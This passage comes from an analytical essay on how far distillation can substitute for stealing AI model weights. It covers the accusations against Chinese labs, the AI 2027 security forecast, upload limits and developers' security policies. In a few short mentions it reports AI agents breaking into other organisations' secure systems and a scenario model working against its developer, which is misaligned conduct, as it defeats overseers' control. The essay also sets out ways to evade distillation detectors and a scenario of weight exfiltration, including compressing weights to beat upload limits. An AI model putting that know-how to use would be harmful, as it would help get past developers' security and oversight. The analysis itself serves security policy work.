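| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would satisfy censors | 0.75 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | 17 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | 65 billion |

Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. None of the three had responded publicly when the news site TechInformed reported the accusation.

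The exchanges would total about 80 billion tokens. That is a lot for post-training, though far less than the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. In 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to teach several smaller models to reason, or 4 billion tokens if each example was also 5,000 tokens long. MiniMax's exchanges alone would provide 16 times as many examples, although it probably discarded some.

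OpenAI made a similar complaint to Congress in a memo the same month. According to Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters, who saw the memo, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models automatically and had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* puts it at 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. At 5,000 tokens per exchange, that would be 144 billion tokens.

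By then the White House had taken up the issue. On 23 April its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). His memo named no companies (Defense One, 2026). He promised to share intelligence with American developers and look for ways to punish offenders. China's Foreign Ministry called the claims groundless. An article published by Fudan University in Shanghai treated them as the start of a new round of technology controls, which it attributed to American unease about Chinese open models.

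In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai of distillation, as well as the original three companies, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said that the Chinese government probably knew, and that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) offers some support for this, as it mentions one case of illicit distillation that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. A Chinese embassy spokesperson rejected the agencies' accusations, and none of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026).

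Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and most of the models on the list came out after that. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so DeepSeek couldn't have used either by the middle of the year. DeepSeek updated V3 and R1 during 2025, which may explain why some of the later models are on the list. The central accusation may still be true, but the errors are a reason not to rely on the list for how any particular model was made.

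American companies also distil one another's models. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that OpenAI noted Elon Musk's admission in court that xAI had trained its models on OpenAI's output when it announced that it would withdraw its own models from the coding tool Cursor. Distillation may be at least as useful to a domestic competitor as to a Chinese one, because the domestic competitor can get access more easily.

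### How much the answers helped

The agencies and Toner disagree about how important distillation is. The agencies call it the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy for developing AI, and say its scale and sophistication prove this. Toner thinks there is strong evidence that the companies use distillation, but she thinks several other factors, including their own scientists' inventiveness, matter at least as much. She says a developer can use distillation to speed up or skip some stages of training, but not to take a whole model.

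The scale of the campaigns is weak evidence of their importance, because answers are cheap. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, 80 billion tokens would cost $3.2 million. The companies may well have paid less, since according to the agencies they bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would pay $3.2 million even for a small improvement.

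Training on the answers also takes little computing power. Training takes about six operations per weight per token. If a rival's model used 1 trillion weights for each token, one pass through 80 billion tokens would take $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations. The thief with 16,000 chips from the earlier example, running them at 40 per cent of full speed, could finish in 21 hours. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale strengthens the case for export controls because it requires advanced chips. That requirement is much weaker for training on text that the teacher has already written than it may be for reinforcement learning, in which the student has to write and test huge numbers of answers. The rival mainly needs its chips to build a good base model beforehand.

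No public experiment has settled the disagreement. To measure the effect, a laboratory would have to train the same base model with and without the teacher's answers, and the Chinese companies have published no such comparison. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* also says that the public record doesn't yet show how much any one laboratory relies on distillation. It supports a bill in Congress that would require the government to find out and would authorise sanctions against the companies responsible.

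ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories save about seven months by following American ones closely. That is a rough upper limit on what distillation saves them, because distillation accounts for only part of the gain. Even with distillation, their models remain six or seven months behind American ones, and a thief who stole the newest model could still gain that much time.

### Which abilities transfer

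Some of the best evidence on reasoning comes from DeepSeek's paper on R1, published in January 2025. DeepSeek used R1 as the teacher and trained smaller open-weight models from other companies on 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. For comparison, it used reinforcement learning instead on one of those models, Alibaba's 32-billion-weight Qwen. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on the first try.

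| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's answers | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, trained by reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B, trained on R1's answers | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The 32-billion-weight student came within about 10 points of its teacher, R1, on every test, although R1 has more than 20 times as many weights. It also scored much higher than the same base model did after its own reinforcement learning, so for a model of that size, copying the results of someone else's reinforcement learning worked better than repeating the process. The smallest student was trained on the same examples but got less than half of R1's score on each test, so the base model matters a great deal.

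A student may not need many examples. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, also from 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained another 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. The student solved 8 of the 30 questions on AIME 2024 before training and 15 afterwards. It solved 17 when the researchers also made it work for longer, and the teacher solved 18.

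A thousand worked examples can't contain much mathematics. The student model presumably already had most of the knowledge it needed and learned to use it by working in longer steps and checking them. This kind of distillation should work best for a laboratory that already has a strong base model, as the leading Chinese companies do.

Students have done less well on agent tasks. In *SWE-smith*, another paper from 2025, Yang, Lieret and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet fix bugs in real software and kept about 5,000 successful attempts, with every command and result. A 32-billion-weight student trained on these records solved 40 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, while the teacher solved nearly 60 per cent. The student was a strong open model for its time, but its success rate was only about two-thirds of its teacher's, compared with about nine-tenths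 for the Qwen student in mathematics.

Small differences between student and teacher also grow with the length of the task. Suppose the teacher gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and the student 97 per cent, and any mistake ruins the task. Over 10 steps, the teacher succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the student 74 per cent. Over 100 steps, those rates fall to 37 and 5 per cent. Training on records of successful attempts makes this worse, because the student rarely sees how to recover from a mistake. Having the teacher grade the student's own attempts would help, and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader.

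Recent Chinese models show the same pattern, if the agencies are right about where their training data came from. The agencies say that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that Z.ai did this to improve step-by-step reasoning. In CAISI's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came much closer to Claude Mythos Preview on public mathematics problems than on unpublished programming problems. On the programming problems it did worse than even Opus 4.6, which is older than the Opus model Z.ai allegedly copied. Kratsios described distilled models similarly in an April memo. ASIS International paraphrased him as saying that they "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks", and Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage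 to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports him as saying that they don't reproduce the full performance of the originals.

None of these experiments tested whether a student model learns to do AI research. Much of what research models do well is writing code, running experiments and improving a score, and these skills resemble those that students have already learned. MiniMax and Moonshot allegedly targeted coding and tool use by agents, which are close to what a laboratory would want for automating its own engineering. Claude doesn't refuse to help with training code, so refusals wouldn't be an obstacle either.

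Research taste would be much harder to copy. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested spent less than $1,500 each on calls to the model, so a rival could collect records of 1,000 such projects for under $1.5 million, plus the cost of the experiments. But a student trained on those records would learn the agents' habit of settling on an idea too early and explaining away objections. To select only the good projects, the rival would need experts to read them, which would take far longer than checking a mathematics answer with an automatic test. Even 1,000 good projects might be too few, because each contains only a few important decisions.

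A more capable model would produce better training examples. If a developer sold access to a future model with excellent research taste, a rival could collect thousands of its successful projects, or have it judge research plans written by the rival's own model. The developer could prevent this by keeping it private, unless somebody stole the model's answers.

### Hidden reasoning and weak base models

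DeepSeek had an advantage over any outside distiller in the R1 experiment because it had its teacher model's full output. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and developers of closed models often show customers only a summary of this reasoning. Without the full reasoning, the student model is trained on correct answers but not on the false starts and checks that led to them.

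Distillers have looked for ways around this. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write out that reasoning step by step, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. A model that explains an answer afterwards may leave out its mistakes, which could make the explanation a poor guide to solving a new problem. Such explanations could still be useful for training because they connect the question to the answer. However, the published scores don't show how much a student loses by learning from them.

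Brundage expects that some attackers will want the weights even when they can distil the model, particularly where the base model matters a lot. He also thinks people sometimes overstate what distillation has achieved. When he wrote, he had seen no conclusive proof that DeepSeek distilled R1 from OpenAI's o1, and R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various tests.

### Copying the results of reinforcement learning

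How much a thief loses by distilling a model instead of stealing it depends on where the model's ability comes from. A pre-release reviewer of *AI 2027* later argued in a forum discussion that Dean's security forecast had overlooked this. Developers now spend a great deal on reinforcement learning. If most of a model's value came from that stage, a rival could perhaps copy the results into another base model and get "huge returns". Copying them would matter less if most of the value came from a massive pretrained model, as *AI 2027* seems to assume. The reviewer thought either was possible.

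Suppose a research model has 100 units of ability, some from pretraining and the rest from reinforcement learning. Suppose also that a rival's own base model is half as good, and that distillation copies 80 per cent of what the research model gained from reinforcement learning.

| Source of the teacher's ability | Student's ability | What stealing the weights would add |
|---|---|---|
| 30 from pretraining, 70 from reinforcement learning | $15 + 56 = 71$ | 29 |
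| 70 from pretraining, 30 from reinforcement learning | $35 + 24 = 59$ | 41 |

Simple addition probably overestimates how well the student would perform. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-weight model learned much less from the same examples than its 32-billion-weight one, which suggests that a weak base also limits how much of the gain from reinforcement learning a rival can copy. A rival whose base model was nearly as good as the developer's would lose much less. The R1 results support the reviewer's argument in mathematics and programming, where it is easy to score answers automatically, but they provide little evidence about research that takes weeks.

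The argument also applies to models that nobody outside the company can query. A spy or hacker who could run an unreleased model on the developer's machines could have it write training examples and steal those instead of the weights. At 5,000 tokens per example and about four bytes per token, 800,000 examples would fill 16 gigabytes. The weights in Dean's forecast fill 2 terabytes, or 125 times as much. The thief would need a good base model and some time to train it, but wouldn't have to get the weights out of the data centre.

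The reviewer had become less optimistic that limits on outgoing data would prevent theft, partly because distillation might help compress a model. The reviewer therefore guessed that China would have stolen the results of OpenBrain's reinforcement learning again, from Agent-3 or Agent-4. But the reviewer expected leaving out this theft to make only a moderate difference to the forecast, because protecting algorithmic secrets is probably even harder. A developer that could stop spies from taking a kilobyte of secrets should also be able to stop them from taking gigabytes of answers.

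### What defences cost legitimate users

Providers try to detect distillation from patterns of use. Tens of thousands of similar requests for help with data analysis look suspicious when they come from coordinated accounts, even though a single such request looks harmless. The agencies suggest looking for accounts that run around the clock or new subscriptions that reach their maximum use immediately. Distillers respond by spreading their requests more widely. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and mixed distillation with other customers' requests. When the company banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

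O'Brien quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who compares the task to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Even an accurate detector would make many mistakes. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and 1,000 of them belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would flag 900 distillers' accounts and 9,990 legitimate ones, so about 92 per cent of the flagged accounts would be legitimate.

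These mistakes would matter more if the provider followed some of the agencies' other advice. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers suspected distillers receive, and Help Net Security reports that they also suggest moving suspects to weaker models without telling them. A legitimate customer who was secretly given worse answers would have no reason to appeal. A distiller might notice, because Chinese companies already check answer quality for signs of such countermeasures, according to the agencies.

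Anthropic has tightened its identity checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups because distillers often posed as them, so genuine students and small companies must now do more to prove who they are. Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation harder, but it also makes it harder for customers to find where an answer went wrong. Brundage doubts that a developer can do much to prevent distillation without making its product less useful, and Toner warns that some defences could hurt American companies commercially or divert resources from countering other threats.

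Toner prefers measures that help against several threats at once, such as sharing information about attackers. American developers share some through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but Just Security reports that they hold back because they aren't sure what competition law allows them to tell each other. A distiller banned by one company can therefore move to another company's model and keep collecting answers.

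## Forecasts and company policies on weight security

If a stolen research model would give a rival something it can't buy or copy, developers have more reason to protect their weights as they automate research. *AI 2027* predicts that they will improve their security, but too late to stop China from stealing one model. Dean's supplement gives the source of most of the forecast's numbers.

### Security levels through 2027

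Dean adapts RAND's five levels by adding a time limit. A developer reaches level 4 for weight security if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping a level 4 attacker, such as a state-backed group with 100 specialists, from stealing its best model's weights in under two months. The developer still meets the standard if the attacker needs three months to steal the weights.

The table gives his forecasts for OpenBrain and DeepCent.

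| Date | Size of the best model's weights | OpenBrain's level | DeepCent's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 terabytes | 2 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 4 terabytes | 2 | 1 |
| December 2026 | 8 terabytes | 3 | 3 |
| April 2027 | 10 terabytes | 3 | 4 |
| August 2027 | 8 terabytes | 4 | 4 |
| December 2027 | 5 terabytes | 5 | 5 |

Dean put American start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in late 2024 and thought Google might be at level 3. He expected little change in 2025 because DeepSeek's free models had come close to the best American ones, so American companies would still gain more from giving their staff easy access to weights than from restricting it. In his forecast, models become useful enough in research in 2026 that a six-month lead over China is worth protecting. The companies then start to restrict fast connections out of their data centres, which Dean considers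 the main difficulty in reaching level 3. China improves its security at about the same time, mostly because it fears American sabotage.

The weights file grows until early 2027 and then shrinks, because automated researchers find ways to get the same ability from a smaller model. Their work therefore makes weights more valuable and easier to move.

To steal 10 terabytes within two months, a thief must move 5 terabytes a month, the rate Dean gives for April 2027. His earlier rates don't fit his definition. For December 2026 he gives 2.5 terabytes a month, at which an 8-terabyte file would take more than three months to steal.

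### Polls, trends and judgement

Part of the forecast extrapolates from past trends, but the most important steps rest on judgement or on two small polls. Twenty-seven people answered the first poll at an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024, and ten answered the second in an online session in January 2025.

| Step in the forecast | Basis |
|---|---|
| American start-ups are at level 2 in 2024 | Judgement, assuming that about 1,000 employees at these companies work with weights |
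| They reach level 3 in 2026 | Judgement about when a lead becomes worth protecting |
| Weights files reach 10 terabytes by April 2027 | Past growth in model size, adjusted slightly downwards |
| Files shrink after that | The scenario's own assumptions about automated research |
| China steals weights in early 2027 | Judgement; in the first poll, 21 of 27 people thought a state would probably steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030 |
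| The US government finds out within a month | Second poll, which put the chance at 46.9 per cent |
| Getting from level 3 to level 5 takes about 12 months | Second poll, which gave a 32.8 per cent chance that the government would urgently raise security to level 5 within six months of learning of a theft |
| OpenBrain reaches level 5 by December 2027 | Second poll, which gave a 41.5 per cent chance that a computing cluster the size of OpenAI's Stargate project would do so before 2028 |

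Dean raised the first and last answers from the second poll, because AI advances faster in the scenario than the participants may have expected. This is a reasonable way to keep the story consistent, but it makes the security forecast depend on the scenario's fast progress. The participants themselves thought each of the three events less likely than not. Multiplying their first two answers gives about a 15 per cent chance ($0.469 \times 0.328$) that the government would discover a theft within a month and then reach level 5 within six more.

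The larger poll also gives reasons to doubt that level 5 will come quickly. Seventeen of the 27 people agreed that no company would secure its weights to level 5 without legal pressure and government help. Fifteen disagreed that the government could secure a whole frontier project to that level in less than six months, even with a budget of more than $100 billion. Dean's 12-month timeline is compatible with those answers, but nobody has tried it. People who attend AI security workshops may be more worried about theft than other security professionals are.

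### How China takes Agent-2

In the scenario's theft, the attackers use an insider's administrator credentials to get into OpenBrain's servers. The servers use confidential computing, but the attackers get around it by obtaining the encryption keys through a side channel, a technique that recovers secrets from traces a computation leaves in the processor. They then wait for a routine update, or start one themselves, and intercept the weights as the servers load them.

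Each of about 25 servers leaks a roughly 100-gigabyte piece of the weights. At just under 1 gigabyte a second, each transfer takes a couple of minutes. The data centre can send out around 100 gigabytes a second in total, so a few of these transfers at a time would not cause a large spike in traffic.

*AI 2027* gives Agent-2's size as about 3 terabytes, much less than the 8 to 10 terabytes in Dean's table for those months. The difference hardly affects the outcome, because moving 3 terabytes in two hours requires an average of about 0.4 gigabytes a second, and at that speed 10 terabytes would take less than seven hours.

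Brundage hoped that data centres built around confidential computing would make weights much easier to protect than secrets. In the scenario, OpenBrain has confidential computing but still loses its weights, because the attackers combine a hardware flaw with an employee's access. OpenBrain also has a fast connection to the outside world, and closing it is the easiest fix.

The President responds to the theft with cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do no serious immediate damage, because by then China has moved 40 per cent of its AI computing power to a single site that it has cut off from outside networks.

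### What the theft does for China

In the *AI 2027* scenario, Chinese researchers have tested Agent-2, put it to work and trained it further by August 2027. DeepCent is then two months behind OpenBrain, down from about six months a year earlier. But it is still advancing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it is short of chips.

Dean's progress multipliers show the lead shrinking a little and then growing:

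| Date | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | OpenBrain's divided by DeepCent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| April 2027, two months after the theft | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |

These figures understate the difference in speed, because DeepCent has fewer chips and would be slower even without AI. In August, American companies have 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, including OpenBrain's 20 per cent, and China has 10 per cent. If the American lead came under threat, the US government could take over other companies' data centres and raise OpenBrain's share to 50 per cent. China has no comparable reserve, because DeepCent already uses nearly all of the country's chips.

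Stolen weights give the thief more research labour, but in the scenario labour stops being scarce. By September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each of which is better at AI research than any person and thinks about 50 times as fast. They speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold, because OpenBrain lacks the compute to test more of their ideas. Once both sides have more good ideas than they can test, the side with more chips pulls ahead. This assumes that labour is a poor substitute for experiments, which Whitfill and Wu could neither confirm nor rule out with their data.

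Measuring the gap in months also makes China look closer than it is. In mid-2026, China is six months behind OpenBrain, which at OpenBrain's multiplier of 1.5 equals 9 months of ordinary algorithmic research. The gap is down to two months in summer 2027, but OpenBrain's multiplier is 10 in June and 25 in August, so those two months equal between 20 and 50 months of ordinary research.

The theft may matter most because it makes the United States less willing to pause. When OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, it wants to stop using the model. Those who want to continue point out that DeepCent is just two months behind. With a six-month lead, OpenBrain could have paused for a few months and stayed in front. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner similarly argued that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make AI safe but a lead of one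 or two months would not.

In *AI 2027*, China makes progress partly by using Agent-2's stolen weights and partly through its last spy, who passes on Agent-3's design and the plans for Agent-4. The scenario has no version in which China keeps its spies but fails to steal Agent-2, so readers can't tell how much of the four-month gain comes from the weights.

### Upload limits

After the theft, OpenBrain limits how much data can leave its data centres. If outgoing traffic is slow enough, a thief who has broken into the servers still has to stay there undetected for months to copy out the weights.

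Data centres that train a model together have to exchange weights quickly, so a company cannot simply close every fast connection. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, OpenBrain shuts most external connections but keeps the ones between those data centres, with more monitoring and an extra layer of encryption. These remaining links are a weakness. Kokotajlo and Lifland say elsewhere in their notes that it is unclear whether such cables, and especially the points where they join, are safe from eavesdroppers.

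AI 2027 forecasts that by May 2027, stealing the 10-terabyte Agent-3 in the same way would take more than three months. In its scenario, a top-priority Chinese operation might still succeed, but American intelligence agencies are confident they would at least know about it in advance.

The pre-release reviewer who thought distillation might help a thief compress a model also doubted upload limits because developers were moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, which would leave a thief less data to upload. The reviewer guessed that China would probably have stolen the full weights of Agent-3 or Agent-4 too.

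A simple formula gives the transfer time:

$$t = \frac{S}{c \times r}$$

Here $S$ is the size of the file, $c$ is how many times smaller the thief can make it, and $r$ is the limit on outgoing data. If 10 terabytes takes three months, $r$ is 3.3 terabytes a month, or about 1.3 megabytes a second. A thief can compress weights by storing each one less precisely. Dean's file sizes assume 8 bits per weight. Using 4 bits per weight halves the file, usually with a small loss of quality, and using 2 bits cuts it to a quarter, with a larger loss.

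| File | Not compressed | Compressed to half | Compressed to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 terabytes | 3 months | 45 days | 23 days |
| 2 terabytes | 18 days | 9 days | 4.5 days |

Halving the 10-terabyte file is enough to bring the theft under Dean's two-month limit. A thief might finish copying a 2-terabyte model over a long weekend. To make the smallest of these files take three months, the developer would have to lower its transfer-rate limit twentyfold, to about 64 kilobytes a second.

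A developer that serves many customers could not do that. If 200,000 copies of a model each write 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, they send out about 104 terabytes of text a month, or 31 times the original limit. The developer would need a separate channel for customers' answers that carried only text. Upload limits are therefore easiest to apply to a model the developer keeps for its own research, like Agent-3, because its answers can stay inside.

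The limit also has to cover all of the developer's data centres together, because a thief could otherwise take a different fifth of the file from each of five sites at once and finish in a fifth of the time. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the file out on a hard drive, since 10 terabytes fits on one. In *AI 2027*, some Chinese officials suggest physically infiltrating a data centre for their next attempt.

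One of the scenario's authors responded to the criticism by saying that whether to include a second theft had been a toss-up. They settled on one theft partly because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another attempt slower and harder, and partly because China, only two or three months behind, would gain too little from it. The second reason seems weaker. If two months of research at the frontier equal years of ordinary research, as they do in the scenario by August, China has a great deal to gain.

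In May 2025, when Anthropic introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4, it said it had put preliminary limits on data leaving the systems that hold its weights. It hoped eventually to tighten these upload limits enough that a thief would find it very hard to get a model out before someone noticed.

### How the forecasts have held up

*AI 2027* places the first theft of frontier weights in February 2027. Events up to December 2026 can show whether the conditions for the theft are developing on schedule, but they can't confirm or refute the forecast itself.

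AI seems to be speeding up research later than *AI 2027* forecast. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, said in discussing its grading that it had overestimated AI's effect on research in early 2025. At the time of publication, it did not know about a METR study in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. It now thinks AI sped up research in late 2025 by about as much as it had previously thought AI did in early 2025. It adds that this may make the forecast look worse than it deserves, because part of the error was in the starting point and AI's contribution did grow during 2025.

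By July 2025 the authors had moved their median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers a year and a half later, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. Dean expects companies to tighten security because models speed up research, so if that speed-up comes later, both the theft and the better security probably will too.

Anthropic's security is the easiest to compare with Dean's forecast. The protections it introduced in May 2025, which it calls the ASL-3 security standard, are meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, much like RAND's level 3. But Dean's level 3 also requires a developer to stop insiders. That same month, Anthropic amended the standard to no longer require protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process weights. In *AI 2027*, China uses the credentials of such employees. Dean also provides a finer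 scale, on which he put OpenBrain at 2.7 by the end of 2025. That seems about right for a company that meets much of level 3 but doesn't protect against some insiders.

No theft of a leading American developer's weights appears to be publicly known. Alper wrote in the Reuters report *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (autumn 2026) that there were few known cases of model weight theft, compared with many reports of distillation. The confirmed or alleged losses so far are mostly of other kinds, such as the files Ding took and the distillation that US agencies blame on six Chinese companies. That distillation targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

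The absence of confirmed thefts is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company might not notice a theft or might not announce one. Alper reported that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights. He also asked how the companies protect their weights. He warned that China could instantly wipe out America's lead by stealing an advanced model. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

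Alper also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that some of their agents broke into other organisations' secure systems, and that Meta and Google had seen similar behaviour. No one has reported that any weights left the companies in these incidents. But a developer that can't reliably keep an agent inside a test environment may also have trouble controlling what else leaves its network.

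In June 2024, in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say whether the leaks happened. Ding's theft can't confirm the prediction, because he copied his files before Aschenbrenner made it.

Aschenbrenner expected reinforcement learning to be part of the next great advance, and DeepSeek used it to train R1. China therefore got a version of at least one of the breakthroughs he had in mind, but R1 came after OpenAI's o1, so it is weak evidence of a leak. Aschenbrenner also expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. China's lag of about seven months is consistent with the secrets having leaked, but also with Chinese researchers being skilled and having plenty of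 Claude's answers to learn from.

An outside assessment, *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), rates three of Aschenbrenner's eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong and four as undecided. It does not grade the prediction about leaks. The prediction it rates as wrong is that open models would fade while secret algorithms gave American companies a lasting advantage. In mid-2026 the scorecard put the best open models three to six months behind the best closed ones. Its author, who disclosed that Claude had helped with the research and drafting, concludes that locking up weights and methods delays a country's rivals but doesn't keep the technology from them.

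One reader objected that open models were still far behind the frontier and that investors clearly valued secrecy. The author partly agreed, and said that a gap of more than about 18 months, lasting two generations of models, would reopen the question. For the theft of a research model, a few months could matter. A three-month delay equals 30 months of ordinary research if research is moving at 10 times its normal speed, but less than five months if it is moving at 1.5 times.

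### What developers have promised to do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have policies that require or recommend stronger security once a model can do enough AI research. They revise these policies often. The thresholds below come from the 2025 versions: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of March, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

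| Developer | What the model can do | Security response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | ASL-3 |
| Anthropic | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4, meant to stop state attackers |
| OpenAI | Help every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | OpenAI's "High" security controls |
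| OpenAI | Automate AI research fully, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |
| Google DeepMind | Speed up AI progress substantially compared with the past | About RAND level 3 |
| Google DeepMind | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | About RAND level 4 |

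Google DeepMind comes closest to accepting the argument that a stolen research model could produce better models for a thief who has enough chips. Its 2025 framework warns that someone with unrestricted access to a model that automates research, and enough computing power, could soon reach capabilities far more powerful than the others the framework covers. It recommends exceptional security for such a model even if the cost is high.

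Anthropic and OpenAI gave a different main reason. Both worried that AI development could outpace their ability to find and deal with new risks, including losing control of a model. That is a good reason for caution, but it would apply even if no rival could use a stolen copy, so their thresholds are compatible with the argument about theft but don't depend on it. None of the three policies contains the claim that weights will become more valuable than algorithmic insights.

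The promises also differ in strength. Google DeepMind calls its security levels recommendations, and says one company's precautions will do much less good if others don't take similar ones. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic made the firmest promise in its 2025 policy, which was to pause development if it could not meet the required standard. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise for cases where it has no significant lead over a competitor. A company in a close race could therefore keep developing a research model that it cannot yet protect.

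A California law, SB 53, has required large developers since January 2026 to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased weights from theft. But the developers choose the level of protection and can change it if they publish the change and their reasons.

Google DeepMind's position has changed the most since Aschenbrenner wrote about it. In 2024 it had its own security scale from 0 to 4 and, by his account, admitted to being at level 0, with only the most basic measures. In February 2025 it began recommending a security level in line with RAND's levels for each dangerous capability, and its 2026 framework still recommends such a level for models with critical research ability.

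A security threshold based on how much a model speeds up research is a better guide to what a thief would gain than one based on whether the model can replace an employee. In *AI 2027*, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 50 per cent faster without replacing its researchers. A developer that waited to add stronger security until a model could do an entry-level researcher's whole job might give a model like Agent-1 only ordinary protection. METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on similar grounds.

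The recommended levels might also be too low to stop the thief in the scenario. Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's pace but can't replace its best scientists, so Google DeepMind's framework would probably place it at the lower threshold and recommend about level 3. OpenBrain is at level 3 when China steals Agent-2. Even the higher threshold calls only for about level 4, while a top-priority operation by the Chinese state is a level 5 attack.
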